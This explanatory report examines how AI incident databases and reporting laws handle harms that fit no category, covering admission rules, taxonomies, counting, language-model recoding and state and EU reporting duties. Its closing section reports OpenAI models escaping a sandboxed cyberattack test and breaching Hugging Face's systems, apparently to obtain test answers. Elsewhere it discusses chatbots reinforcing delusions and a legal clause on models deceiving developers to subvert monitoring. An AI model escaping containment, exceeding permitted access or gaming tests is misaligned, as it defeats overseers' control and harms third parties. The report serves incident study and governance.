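# How AI incident reporting schemes cope with harms that fit no existing category

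## What is an AI incident reporting scheme, and how does a harm fall between its categories?

An AI incident reporting scheme collects accounts of harm in which an artificial intelligence (AI) system played a part. A user, a journalist, an employee or the company that built the system reports what happened. Whoever runs the scheme decides whether the report belongs in the record and, if it does, files it under a heading such as physical injury or financial loss. Aviation has had such schemes since the 1970s, but they are new in AI. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) notes that the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, still called "AI incident" an "emerging term" in 2024.

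A scheme's categories reflect the harms its designers had seen or imagined, but AI systems can cause others. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, warn that capabilities that emerge only after a system's release may produce unanticipated types of incident. They also list psychological manipulation and damage to mental health among the harms that traditional safety science did not consider.

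### Who reports to whom

The most visible schemes are databases that anyone can read, most of them run by non-governmental groups. The AI Incident Database takes submissions from the public, while the OECD's monitor uses software to gather news stories. These databases are meant to help people learn from failures and avoid repeating them, though it is unclear how well they do this. Wei and Heim note that they often lack the information needed to learn about safety, and that most of the AI Incident Database's top contributors come from civil society, with little involvement from industry or government.

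Some laws require developers to report incidents to a public authority. Under the EU AI Act, providers must report "serious incidents" to national regulators. California's SB 53 requires developers of the most advanced models to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and New York has adopted California's definition. Such reporting usually serves accountability, since a regulator that learns of a harm can order a correction or impose a penalty.

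AI companies also run their own schemes. Users complain, staff raise concerns and automated monitors flag suspicious exchanges. The company investigates, tries to fix the fault, and decides how much to tell the public beyond what the law requires. A large share of complaints probably goes no further than the company. In a European Commission poll that Wei and Heim cite, 81% of consumers who reported a faulty product went to the retailer or service provider, 26% to the manufacturer and only 10% to a government agency. Automated monitoring does not replace reports from people. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than monitors, reported 38.3% of the incidents. Yet in 2025 some model developers had no way for users to report harm, and some existing forms did not capture what the harm was.

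Few schemes serve both learning and accountability, because someone who expects a fine will not volunteer a mistake. A scheme built for learning can accept vague and puzzling accounts of unforeseen harms, whereas a legal duty must specify in advance what a company has to report.

### The rules that decide what gets recorded

An *AI incident* is an event in which an AI system plays a part in harm. A *near miss* is an event that could have caused harm but did not. Schemes differ on whether near misses count as incidents. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) explains that the AI Incident Database's editors accept "near harm" events, while the OECD reserves the word "incident" for actual harm and records events that could plausibly lead to harm as hazards. If AI resembles medicine, most observable events are near misses. Wei and Heim describe a hospital study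 in which 82% of reported safety incidents did no harm and fewer than 1% did major harm.

Every scheme has an *admission rule*, the definition that decides whether it accepts a report. Laws and company policies have a *reporting trigger*, the condition that obliges someone to report. They differ partly in timing. An editor applies an admission rule to a report that has already arrived, while a company's lawyers may apply a trigger before anyone outside the company has heard of the event. Outsiders may therefore never learn of an event that doesn't meet the trigger.

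Coders then sort the admitted reports by a *taxonomy*, the scheme's set of categories. Some taxonomies classify the cause of a failure and others the harm that followed. A taxonomy can also have its own admission rule. *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) says that a taxonomy from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, hosted by the AI Incident Database, lists four elements an event must have to count as an AI harm. Many taxonomies include a *residual category*, such as "other" or "unclear", for whatever fits nowhere else. A *counting rule* determines how many entries an event produces and under which heading.

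### Four ways to lose a harm

An invented case shows how a harm can fall between categories. Colin, a widower, talks every evening for seven months with a companion chatbot. Its replies repeatedly suggest that his daughter wants his house. He stops answering her calls and misses her wedding. He also spends £340 on extra conversation time and sleeps badly. His daughter finds the transcripts and writes to a scheme that has three classes: injury, property loss and discrimination. She complains that the chatbot turned her father against his family, a harm that none of the classes covers.

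**The admission rule excludes it.** The rule may require a specific event, and Colin's estrangement has no date. Or it may require damage to a body, property or a legal right, and a broken relationship is none of these. A scheme needs some such rule, because a threshold set too low would overwhelm the staff with reports of little use. But unless the editor keeps a record of refusals, nobody can later find out how many similar letters came in.

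American data-breach law had a comparable gap. Several states exempted breaches of encrypted data from their notification rules, so companies did not report breaches in which the thieves had also taken the encryption key. Wei and Heim report Kesari's finding that consumer complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1% where states closed the loophole, which suggests that the exemption had let real harm go unreported. However, schemes can admit more in practice than their rules allow. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* found that the OECD monitor's filters also let through composite narratives and stories about general patterns, although neither is a discrete incident. A story like Colin's might be admitted this way, more or less by luck.

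**A coder forces the harm into the nearest class.** Suppose the editor accepts the letter and the form requires one of the three classes. The only figure in the letter is £340, so the coder picks "property loss". The entry looks complete and precise, but it adds one to the year's property losses, and a researcher who later searches for cases of manipulation will not find it. Of the four failures, this is probably the hardest to detect from the outside, because it doesn't add to a growing number of unclassified incidents. Careful coders can make this mistake too. Sidhu and colleagues observe that reasonable people may classify the same incident differently even when the categories are good.

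**It goes under "other".** If the scheme has a residual category, the coder can acknowledge the poor fit. Colin's case then sits beside a delivery robot that blocked a fire exit, a submission too garbled to understand, and perhaps reports from two more families with the same story. The text of the report is kept, which is better than refusing it. But a count of "other" doesn't show which kinds of harm it includes, and the category can grow until it holds most of the scheme's incidents. Sidhu and colleagues give the example of a taxonomy based on AI methods and written before the transformer, the design behind today's language models, which would now put most incidents under "other". It is more informative to record that the taxonomy itself did not apply, as *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), a collection of failures by AI agents, does for records outside its taxonomy's scope.

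A conscientious coder might split the harm across all three classes, making each piece look minor. The coder would record the £340 as a small property loss, the bad sleep as a mild injury, and the daughter's remark that the company advertises to the recently widowed as an unproven allegation of discrimination. None of these entries would alarm anyone or meet a reporting trigger that depends on severity, and none mentions the estrangement.

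The same thing can happen across people. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study that pools records from several databases, counts one continuous episode as one incident, so Colin's seven months would be a single incident. A thousand families with the same experience would still count as a thousand small incidents. The study's instructions also favor keeping records separate when it is unclear whether they describe the same incident, because a missed merge leaves a duplicate while a wrong merge erases an incident. This is sensible for distinct accidents but offers less protection against harms that seem insignificant one at a time and are severe in aggregate. Sidhu and colleagues list how to count harm spread across many people as an unsolved problem.

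### What older theory predicts

Three bodies of work from outside AI help to explain these losses. None of them is about AI reporting schemes, so the predictions below are extrapolations. They concern different stages of the reporting process.

Someone has to notice an injury before anyone can report it. Felstiner, Abel and Sarat (1980), in *The Emergence and Transformation of Disputes*, divide the path to a legal dispute into naming (telling oneself that an experience was injurious), blaming (holding someone responsible) and claiming (asking that party for a remedy). They suggest that naming may be the critical step, and that most cases end at an early stage. Their example is asbestosis. Shipyard workers who installed insulation took it for granted that they would have trouble breathing after ten years. Asbestosis became an acknowledged disease and a basis for compensation only when they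 came to regard their condition as a problem.

For AI, this implies that most of the missing harms were never reported. Colin, who believes the chatbot opened his eyes, will never write to a database, and a better form would not change that. It also implies that reports of a new harm will rise once people learn a name for it, whether or not the harm has become more common. A prevalence survey, which asks a sample of people what happened to them whether or not they reported it, could find some of the unreported cases. But Felstiner and colleagues see two difficulties. Asking people about their symptoms is likely to change how they perceive them. Anyone counting injuries must also either impose a definition, which may miss some, or let people apply their own, in which case different people will define the same experience differently. The designer of an admission rule faces much the same choice.

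A person who notices the injury still has to make someone else understand it. The philosopher Miranda Fricker, in *Powerlessness and Social Interpretation* (2006), calls one wrong that can arise here "hermeneutical injustice". People with little social power have less say in forming shared concepts, so they may be unable to make an important experience intelligible to others or even to themselves. Fricker's best-known example is Carmita Wood, who left her job at Cornell University because of her boss's persistent sexual advances, before "sexual harassment" was a common term. When Wood applied for unemployment insurance, she had to explain why she had quit. She gave "personal reasons", and the claim failed (Falbo, *Hermeneutical Injustice*, 2022).

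In *Epistemic Injustice and the Preservation of Ignorance* (2016), Fricker compares Wood with Joe, a character in Ian McEwan's novel *Enduring Love* who is being stalked by a religious fanatic. Joe understands what is happening and could explain it to almost anyone except the police, whose form has "no appropriate box to tick". Colin's daughter is in Joe's position, while Colin would be closer to Wood's if he began to feel uneasy about those evenings. A scheme should therefore expect both vague reports from people who lack the words and clear reports that lose their meaning when a coder fits them to the form. If Fricker is right about power, the losses will fall most heavily on groups that had no hand in writing the taxonomy, though they can also affect others, such as Joe, an educated middle-class man.

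Adding the missing concept may not be enough. Falbo objects that Fricker's account depends entirely on missing concepts, when a distorting concept can also keep people from using a better one they already have. Falbo's example is a Stanford student-athlete who raped an unconscious woman. The concept of rape had been in use for decades, but the image of the "golden boy" made it harder to apply to him. Coders who have filed cases like Colin's under "property loss" for years might also keep doing so after the scheme adds a category for manipulation.

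What happens to a report after it is filed depends on the categories and on the people who maintain them. Bowker and Star (1999), in *Sorting Things Out*, a study of classification systems from medicine to apartheid, argue that each category gives weight to one point of view and silences another. They consider this unavoidable and dangerous, but not bad in itself. In their view, any revised taxonomy will still leave some cases that fit no category, and which cases those are depends on whose concerns shaped the list.

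*Residual Categories* (Star, 2010) examines what gets left over when things are classified. "None of the above" can hold the undiscovered, the shameful and the merely irrelevant, and the label does not separate them. In the early years of AIDS, doctors associated the disease with gay men, and patients who were not gay or not male, such as recipients of blood transfusions, remained puzzling and uncategorised for several years. Rules based on numbers can make matters worse. The standard classification of occupations in Australia and New Zealand has 77 classes for jobs "not elsewhere classified", and places an occupation there when too few people hold it. Star remarks that this rule makes "Prime Minister" a leftover, and a similar rule would do the same to a rare case of bubonic plague.

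A scheme that opens a new category only after some minimum number of reports would treat a rare but grave AI harm in the same way. At first, it would treat the early cases of a common harm little better. In the monitoring systems that Star discusses, people mistake odd readings for errors until the readings accumulate and someone notices them systematically. Colin's case, filed under "other", will look like an oddity until there are enough similar cases and someone has the job of rereading the reports filed there.

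## What do AI incident databases do with a harm that matches no category?

Researchers who study AI incidents rely mostly on three public databases: the AI Incident Database (AIID), the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, and the repository of AIAAIC (AI, Algorithmic and Automation Incidents and Controversies), an independent project. A fourth project, the MIT AI Incident Tracker, recodes AIID's reports and gathers none of its own. When a harm matches none of their categories, these projects mostly keep it as unlabelled text, which researchers can find only by reading the reports or guessing the right search terms.

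### Who decides what gets in

AIID's human editors apply a loose admission rule. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) gives it as "an alleged harm or near harm event to people, property, or the environment" in which an AI system is implicated. The rule requires an event but lists no types of harm, so an editor need not refuse a report just because the harm is new. Anyone may nominate a report, but *Adding Structure to AI Harm* (Hoffmann and Frase, 2023) explains that in practice AIID works from publicly available material such as news articles and academic papers. Colin's daughter could not simply send in the transcripts, because someone would first have to publish an account of her father's case.

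The editors keep some reports that the rule excludes. McGregor, Paeth and Lam (2022), in *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants*, describe a backlog that built up in the review queue during AIID's first two years. One report concerned an AI "prosecutor" under development in China, which had not yet harmed anyone. Another showed that small changes to a street sign could fool a recognition system, but nobody had exploited the weakness. A third was a warning, without a specific example, that deepfakes posed new risks for internet relationships. The editors created a second type of entry for such reports, the "issue", meaning an alleged harm that "has yet to occur or be detected".

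Issues are the closest thing AIID has to a catch-all category for reports that do not meet its admission rule. They matter for new harms because the press may well describe such a harm in general terms before anyone documents a case. However, the category mixes risks that may never materialise with harms already happening to people nobody has interviewed.

The same editors introduced "variants" to deal with repetition. A variant has the same causes, type of harm and AI system as an incident already in the database. McGregor and colleagues expected generative AI to produce incidents faster than editors could write them up individually, and they wanted large sets of examples for safety testing. A new kind of harm can't be recorded as a variant until an editor has opened the first incident for it.

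Some harms are hard to treat as events. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, an algorithm helped to wrongly accuse thousands of families of fraud. Paeth and colleagues point out that nobody can say exactly when the algorithm entered the process, or when the harm ended for families whose children went into foster care. In another entry, YouTube's recommendations reportedly steered election-fraud videos towards people who already doubted the result, but it is unclear whether any one viewer suffered harm. The editors accept such cases anyway, though they concede that these are perhaps the hardest to analyse or compare with others.

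AIAAIC's rule is narrower in one respect, because it defines an incident as a "sudden" event. Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2025) argue in *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* that both databases will tend to miss harms that build up without a single triggering event. Their examples include psychological addiction, isolation and the decline of critical thinking among people who rely heavily on AI. The harm to Colin over his seven months with the chatbot is of this kind.

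The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes a process in which software does the work of editors. A commercial service scans more than 150,000 news articles a day and groups those about the same occurrence into "events". A small language model discards events that seem irrelevant, and a larger one labels each remaining event an incident, a hazard or "unrelated". The models then repeat the process on the individual articles, and each event takes the most common label among its articles. Of about 1,000 AI-related events a day, around ten remain, though the same page elsewhere gives an average of 30.

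To count as an incident, an event must have led to harm to health, disruption of critical infrastructure, a violation of rights, or harm to property, communities or the environment. "Harm to communities" could cover almost anything, so whether an unfamiliar harm is included depends on how a model interprets a few broad words. If the model classifies the event as matching nothing on the list, the event is labelled "unrelated" and never appears on the monitor. Roughly 97 to 99% of what the software examines falls into this residual category. Most of it is presumably ordinary AI news, but outsiders cannot inspect it to check.

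Automation increases the number of entries. The monitor held about 17,629 incidents and hazards in September 2026, by the OECD's count, while AIID had reached incident number 1,618 at the end of July. But the software adds articles to an event for only four days, and the OECD warns that later coverage is likely to become a separate event. A harm that emerges slowly, through a lawsuit or a second family coming forward, may therefore appear as several unconnected entries.

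### Sorting by cause or by harm

AIID hosts several taxonomies and has never adopted an official one, because its founders assumed that reasonable people would classify the same incident differently. Each taxonomy is the responsibility of the group that contributed it. The main three come from Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), the MIT AI Risk Repository, and the Goals, Methods, and Failures (GMF) project. They differ mainly in whether they sort incidents by what went wrong or by who or what was harmed.

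In 2018, a self-driving Uber killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Hoffmann and Frase, who designed CSET's taxonomy, treat the crash as harm to physical health, alongside every other death and injury. This helps a policymaker who wants to know how many people AI has injured. An engineer would rather classify the crash by cause, since the car's software struggled to recognise jaywalkers as pedestrians. That would group it with other recognition failures, including harmless ones, and help someone who wants to prevent the next crash.

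GMF classifies incidents by cause. Its coders record the system's goal, the method behind it and the technical failure. They mark each judgement as "known" or "potential" and keep the passage of the report that supports it. This suits news stories, which rarely include technical details. But many incidents involve no technical failure. A deepfake tool that produces a convincing fake has worked as its user wished, and Paeth and colleagues say that GMF need not apply to such cases. These cases may be a large part of the database. In an earlier version of its results, the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker* labelled 51% of incidents as intentionally caused.

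Lists of methods also go out of date. Sidhu and colleagues warn that a taxonomy written before the transformer would now put most incidents under "other", and the same problem applies directly to lists of methods. GMF includes transformers, but a later design could make its list outdated too. Sidhu and colleagues note that continual revision keeps the categories meaningful but breaks comparability over time.

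Harm categories last longer than technology categories, since a death is the same kind of harm whatever software was involved. Abercrombie, Benbouzid and colleagues (2024), in *A Collaborative, Human-Centred Taxonomy of AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Harms*, chose to classify harms at AIAAIC partly so that their categories would not depend on the technology. Harm categories can still change, though. AIAAIC replaced its previous scheme partly because generative AI and emotion recognition had brought new risks and harms that made the repository difficult to manage.

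Classifying incidents by both cause and type of harm helps when a harm has no name. Coders can file an incident by cause if they understand the mechanism but can't say what kind of injury it did, or by harm if they recognise an injury that nobody can yet explain. They can't classify an incident either way if the harm is unfamiliar and the cause is unknown, which is often the case in the first reports of a new problem.

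### How much ends up under "other"

Hoffmann and Frase gave CSET's framework an "Other" class for both tangible harms, such as injury and financial loss, and intangible ones, such as discrimination. They reasoned that new types of harm keep emerging and that no version of the framework was likely to describe every harm reported. Abercrombie and colleagues' taxonomy for AIAAIC has nine types of harm, divided into 69 specific harms, with no "other". They expect to add to the list, and they let coders record as many harms per incident as they find. MIT has an "other" option for causes, for example when neither a human nor an AI system was clearly responsible.

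Published counts of harms that fit no category are scarce. The AI Incident Database's *CSETv1 Charts* show how CSET's coders classified each incident by economic sector. Of 268 sector codes, three are "other" and one is "unclear", or 1.5% together. This suggests that the sector list, which statisticians have had decades to refine, covers nearly all the incidents. But the charts give no count for harms coded "Other", which would show how often the harm taxonomy fails.

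The charts do show the effect of a second admission rule, CSET's definition of AI harm. It requires that an identifiable or describable victim suffered harm, or a risk of it, that would not have occurred without the AI system's behaviour. Only 174 of the 268 sector codes belong to incidents that meet this definition, so it excludes about a third of what AIID's editors had accepted, far more than "other" and "unclear" account for combined.

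A harm can also be recorded in a database but be hard to find because no label covers it. Ledford (2025), in *Does artificial intelligence harm labour?*, looked for incidents in which AI had harmed people at work. The OECD monitor had one relevant term, "workers", which returned 600 American incidents but also covered people who build AI. AIID had no filter for workers, so Ledford downloaded its 721 incidents, searched the news reports for seven terms such as "hiring" and "workplace death", and read the matches. Of roughly 126 incidents that matched, 57 concerned labour. All six incidents that matched "scheduling" were relevant, but only 11 of the 33 that matched "compensation" were.

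Li and colleagues searched more broadly. Two of them read 499 generative AI incidents from AIID and AIAAIC, starting from a codebook that merged two existing taxonomies, and resolved every disagreement by discussion. Their final list has 41 harms, and they describe only one, "overburdening ecosystems", as new. Their example is a flood of AI-written submissions that led several magazines to close their online submission portals. Finding one new harm in 499 incidents might mean that the existing taxonomies are nearly complete. It might equally mean that editors and journalists mostly pass on harms they already recognise. Li and colleagues' point about cumulative harms at least partly supports the second reading.

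### How far coders agree

A residual category is informative only if coders agree on what belongs in it, and there is little evidence that they do. CSET has two people code each incident independently before a peer review. Paeth and colleagues report that better definitions and examples reduced the differences between coders but did not remove them. Hoffmann and Frase found more disagreement about intangible harms. In one of their cases, an AI camera at a Scottish football match kept mistaking a referee's bald head for the ball, so viewers missed the game. Some people would call this an inconvenience, while others would say it caused the fans or the referee emotional distress.

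AIAAIC's volunteers produced more than 1,000 annotations on 39 incidents in early 2024. They used a standard measure of agreement, Krippendorff's alpha, to find definitions that needed work, but the paper doesn't give its value.

The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) gives the clearest figures, from a pilot in which two reviewers with backgrounds in AI research each classified ten incidents. The pilot measured their agreement with a weighted kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance, and which penalises large disagreements more than small ones. The reviewers scored 0.31 on the severity of harm and 0.56 on the level of risk under the EU AI Act, which are conventionally considered "fair" and "moderate" agreement. Ten incidents is a very small sample, but the result fits what CSET's team saw. If two experts with the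 same instructions differ this much over how serious a known type of harm is, they will probably differ at least as much over whether an odd case is a new type.

### The test case: suicide and delusion after talking to chatbots

Between 2024 and 2026, news outlets reported the suicides of several people, many of them teenagers, who had confided in chatbots, often over thousands of messages. Relatives sued for wrongful death, alleging that the chatbots lacked adequate safeguards. Outlets also reported on people whose false beliefs a chatbot had allegedly reinforced.

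Many of these cases do reach AIID. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) lists 148 incidents that the editors added between May and July 2026. In one, a Montreal web developer died by suicide after conversations with ChatGPT in which OpenAI allegedly failed to intervene. In another, OpenAI's GPT-4o allegedly reinforced a Californian man's delusions before he attempted suicide. A third involves a homicide and assault in Maine by someone whose delusional state was reportedly linked to ChatGPT use. These three incidents date from February to July 2025, so they entered the database about a year later. In each, the delusion or distress became public along with a death, an attempted suicide or an attack. If someone loses a job or a marriage because of a delusion that a chatbot fed, the case may never make the news.

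Atherton placed these cases in an informal group of 11 called "Chatbots and interpersonal, self-harm, or violence risks", together with the alleged use of ChatGPT to plan a mass shooting. An editor who notices a pattern can quickly create a group like this without waiting for a taxonomy committee. But Atherton cautions against using the groups to measure how often a harm occurs, because they partly reflect what the editors chose to research.

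The formal taxonomies handle the deaths much better than the delusions. The placements below follow from their definitions, and individual coders might decide otherwise.

| Taxonomy | A suicide after long conversations with a chatbot | A delusion with no physical injury |
|---|---|---|
| CSET, as applied to AIID | Harm to physical health, if the death would not have happened without the chatbot's behaviour | None of the three intangible harms recorded, unless the coder calls the chatbot's replies "detrimental content" |
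| GMF | A technical failure, "known" or "potential" | A technical failure only if the coder thinks that agreeing with the user counts as one |
| MIT domains | One of seven, perhaps human-computer interaction or system safety | The same |
| MIT severity scale | Physical harm | None of the ten types fits well |
| AIAAIC | Physical and psychological harm | Psychological harm |
| OECD monitor | Death | Psychological harm |

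CSET deliberately left out psychological harm. Hoffmann and Frase list it as a real type of intangible harm, but their version for AIID records only detrimental content, unequal treatment of protected groups, and violations of rights or democratic norms. They chose these because they were relatively frequent in AIID, interested policymakers and were fairly easy to assess. That was reasonable in 2023, but choosing categories by past frequency means that a new harm starts without one, much like the Australian occupations that are too rare to have their own class. MIT's tracker then based its ten types of harm on CSET's work, adding privacy but not psychological harm.

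Before counting a suicide as AI harm, CSET's coders must judge whether the person would have died without the chatbot, and Paeth and colleagues say such questions may be unanswerable. AIID's editors need only find that someone has alleged a link. A suicide can therefore be an incident in AIID but not count as AI harm under CSET's taxonomy, which AIID hosts.

### Why twelve entries gave a count between 10,014 and 110,025

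These cases are harder to count than to classify. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* includes a case study that starts from a precise question about how many conversations there are each year in which an American user seeks support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm and the chatbot encourages those thoughts or fails to discourage them. The researchers had a language model search AIID for incidents that matched every part of the question and estimate how many instances of the harm each entry described.

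For 2024 the model found two matches, both individual suicides, and counted two harms. For 2025 it found 12 matches and estimated between 10,014 and 110,025 harms. Six of the 12 concerned individual cases of suicide, self-harm or suicidal thoughts. Three reported safety tests in which chatbots had given dangerous answers. The other three were composite narratives, or stories about a general pattern, and two of these account for almost all the estimated harms for 2025. One covered a statement by OpenAI about how many of its users show signs of suicidal thinking, and the other covered chatbot characters that seemed designed to promote harm, including suicide.

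The wide range results from AIID's counting rule, which treats each entry as one incident, whether it describes one death or a company's estimate for its entire user base. Counting entries gives both the same weight. If we add up the harms they describe instead, two news stories outweigh all the other entries, and the width of the range mostly reflects how vaguely those stories described their numbers. Neither total shows that the harm grew several thousandfold in a year.

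The OECD monitor returned eight matches for 2024 and 77 for 2025, but much of the apparent rise came from repeated coverage. After the researchers removed duplicates and composite narratives, one individual case remained for 2024 and three for 2025.

The researchers then estimated the total from company data instead of the databases. OpenAI had said that about 0.15% of its weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and had published figures on how often its models responded badly. Applying these rates to all American chatbot users gave about 2.4 million conversations with a bad response in 2024 and 4 million in 2025. Over the same period, the number of conversations in which people sought such support rose from about 4 million to 12 million. By these estimates, the share of conversations with a bad response fell, but the total number grew.

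The estimate assumes that every chatbot behaves like ChatGPT, which is doubtful for companion products popular with teenagers. It also counts bad responses rather than injuries, and most of those conversations may have done no lasting damage. Still, the gap between 12 entries and 4 million conversations suggests that incident databases cannot measure a harm this private, though they can supply detailed cases and a lower bound. The researchers recommend prevalence surveys and data from AI companies to measure how common the harm is.

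Their method also finds only the harms that someone has thought to ask about. It would miss a person who came to believe that a chatbot had chosen them for a mission but who never mentioned suicide or self-harm. The paper says that the approach will not identify new mechanisms of harm.

### What a language model can recode, and what it cannot

Human coding has fallen behind as AIID has grown. By 2024, coders had applied CSET's taxonomy to 214 incidents and GMF to 188, out of more than 750. Each taxonomy covered only about a quarter of the incidents, so its categories were not much use for finding trends.

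Language models have reduced the work of classifying incidents. In *Scalable AI Incident Classification*, Mylius (2025) describes the tool behind the MIT tracker. The tool calls a language model twice for each incident. In the first call, the model reads the raw reports, summarises the incident, identifies the harms and assigns MIT's categories. In the second, it rates the severity of each harm from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic). The second call includes only the structured list of harms, because commentary in the news reports had distorted the model's ratings. The tool stores a short justification for every decision, so a person can see the reason for an error. The tracker covers 1,600 incidents, according to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?*

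Mylius's spot checks suggested that severity was off by one or two points in about 20% of incidents, with a few much larger errors. On a five-point scale, two points separate a negligible harm from a middling one. Errors were more common for harms that depend on interpretation than for quantified ones, a weakness human coders share. The two reviewers in MIT's later pilot agreed poorly on severity, so it is hard to say how many of these errors a second person would also have made.

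That pilot compared eight models' answers with the ones the reviewers had agreed on. On severity, domain and cause, several models matched those answers as closely as the reviewers had matched each other. On the EU AI Act's risk levels, four of the eight did worse than chance. After the team clarified the instructions, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 matched or exceeded the human level on all five classifications. However, the team tested the new instructions on the same ten incidents it had used to write them, and plans to check the result on new ones.

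For unfamiliar harms, the choice of those ten incidents matters more than the scores. The team took one from each of MIT's seven domains and three more from the most common domains, and required each model to choose a single category per taxonomy. Every incident in the test therefore already fit an existing domain. The pilot is good evidence that models can sort familiar cases about as consistently as people do, but it does not show whether a model would flag a case that fits no category or would pick the nearest domain and write a fluent justification for it. MIT is considering having the model score how relevant every category is, which would help because an incident with low scores for all of them would stand out.

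Cheap recoding lets a database apply a new category to old incidents. If CSET added "psychological harm" tomorrow, a model could check every incident since the database began for it. Mylius gives this as a main reason for building the tool. A researcher could also repeat Ledford's search for labour incidents without relying on seven keywords. To keep the counts comparable over time, though, the same model has to recode the old and new records together. When MIT's team ran each model three times on the same incident, Opus 4.6 gave consistent answers 94% of the time and the least consistent model only 69%, so switching models midway could produce a trend by itself.

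A database can recode only the reports it kept. The OECD is now applying its current method to incidents and hazards from before November 2024, but only to those its older software had accepted. AIID is better placed because its editors keep many rejected reports as issues. Neither database can recover a harm that no journalist covered or a detail that the journalist left out. If every article about a suicide omitted the months of delusion before it, a model that recodes those articles with a new category for delusion will still record only the suicide.

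## When must a developer report an event that the law did not foresee?

Public databases record what somebody has already published, while a legal duty to report can cover events that only the developer knows about. But the legislature has to describe those events in advance, so the developer may not have to report a harm that the drafters did not foresee.

Legal duties to report AI incidents are recent. As of July 2025, Wei and Heim counted only two jurisdictions, China and the European Union, that required incident reports about general-purpose AI. California, New York and Illinois have since passed their own laws. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into another company's systems during a test, and lawyers and officials had to work out whether any law obliged OpenAI to tell anyone.

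### What the laws list

California's SB 53 requires developers of "frontier models", meaning those trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, to report every "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The statute, as reproduced by the legal database Counsel Stack, defines such an incident as any of four kinds of event.

One part of the rule depends on the definition of "catastrophic risk", which is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

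New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 copy the four limbs. The EU AI Act uses the term "serious incident" in two separate duties. Article 73 applies to providers of "high-risk" AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants. Article 55 applies to providers of the most powerful general-purpose models, which the Act calls models with systemic risk. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which companies sign voluntarily, sets out how a provider can comply with Article 55.

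| Law | What triggers a report | Deadline | Near misses | Internal testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53, in force since January 2026 | (1) Unauthorised access to, modification of or theft of a frontier model's weights that results in death or bodily injury. (2) Harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised. (3) Loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury. (4) A model's use of deception against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit this, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk. | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Only under limb 4 | Yes, if the event meets a limb |
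| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | The same four limbs | 72 hours from a determination or a reasonable belief; 24 hours for imminent risk | Only under limb 4 | Yes, if the event meets a limb |
| Illinois SB 315, from January 2027 | The same four limbs | 72 hours from a reasonable belief; 24 hours for imminent risk | Only under limb 4 | Yes, if the event meets a limb |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Death or serious harm to health; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; infringement of obligations that protect fundamental rights; serious harm to property or the environment | 2 days for infrastructure, 10 for a death, 15 otherwise | No | Generally not, since the duty concerns systems on the market |
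| EU AI Act, Article 55, with the Code of Practice | The same definition; the Code adds serious cybersecurity breaches | "Without undue delay"; under the Code, 2 days for infrastructure, 5 for cybersecurity breaches, 10 for a death, 15 otherwise | No | Disputed |

Most of these triggers describe harm that has already happened. The deception clause is the exception, and Sidhu and colleagues point out that it alone determines whether a Californian developer must report anything before someone gets hurt.

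The three states differ more in their reporting deadlines than in the events they list. California gives a developer 15 days from the day it discovers a critical safety incident. New York gives it 72 hours from learning facts that support a reasonable belief that one has occurred, according to Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). A company still debating internally what happened could therefore have to report to New York before it has to report to California. Illinois uses the same test as New York, but it is less clear when its reporting duty begins. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* takes effect in January 2027 and gives no later date for incident reports, but Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) lists them among the duties that large developers face from 2028.

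The start date of Article 73 is also unclear. The article was due to apply from August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus, a law amending the AI Act, postponed the obligations for stand-alone high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 (European Parliament, 2026). Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* describes the delay as covering sections 1 to 3 of the Act's Chapter III. Article 73 is in a different chapter, so on a literal reading the reporting duty already applies. But the postponed sections include the rules that decide which systems are high-risk, so there is probably little to report until those rules apply.

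The guidance on Article 73 is a draft, and the final version may differ. The European Commission published it in September 2025 and, according to its *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template*, took comments until 7 November.

None of these laws has a residual category, like the "other" label that a coder at a public database can give a strange case. A developer in California must give "the reasons the incident qualifies as a critical safety incident", so a developer who cannot say which part of that definition the incident meets has nothing to report under the law. The state also encourages voluntary reports, but only about critical safety incidents involving smaller models, so the same definition applies. New York comes closest to a catch-all because its new oversight office, part of the Department of Financial Services, can add reporting requirements by regulation. It could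 therefore respond to an unforeseen kind of event without waiting for the legislature. Illinois has a slower route. From 2029, a state agency must send the legislature a yearly report with any changes it recommends to the law.

### The Hugging Face breach, limb by limb

*When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) describes the event that tested these definitions. OpenAI was measuring how well its models could carry out cyberattacks, and had confined them to an environment without internet access. The models, one of them unreleased, got out and compromised part of the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data, apparently to get the answers to the test. On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had breached its systems, and five days later OpenAI announced that its own models were responsible.

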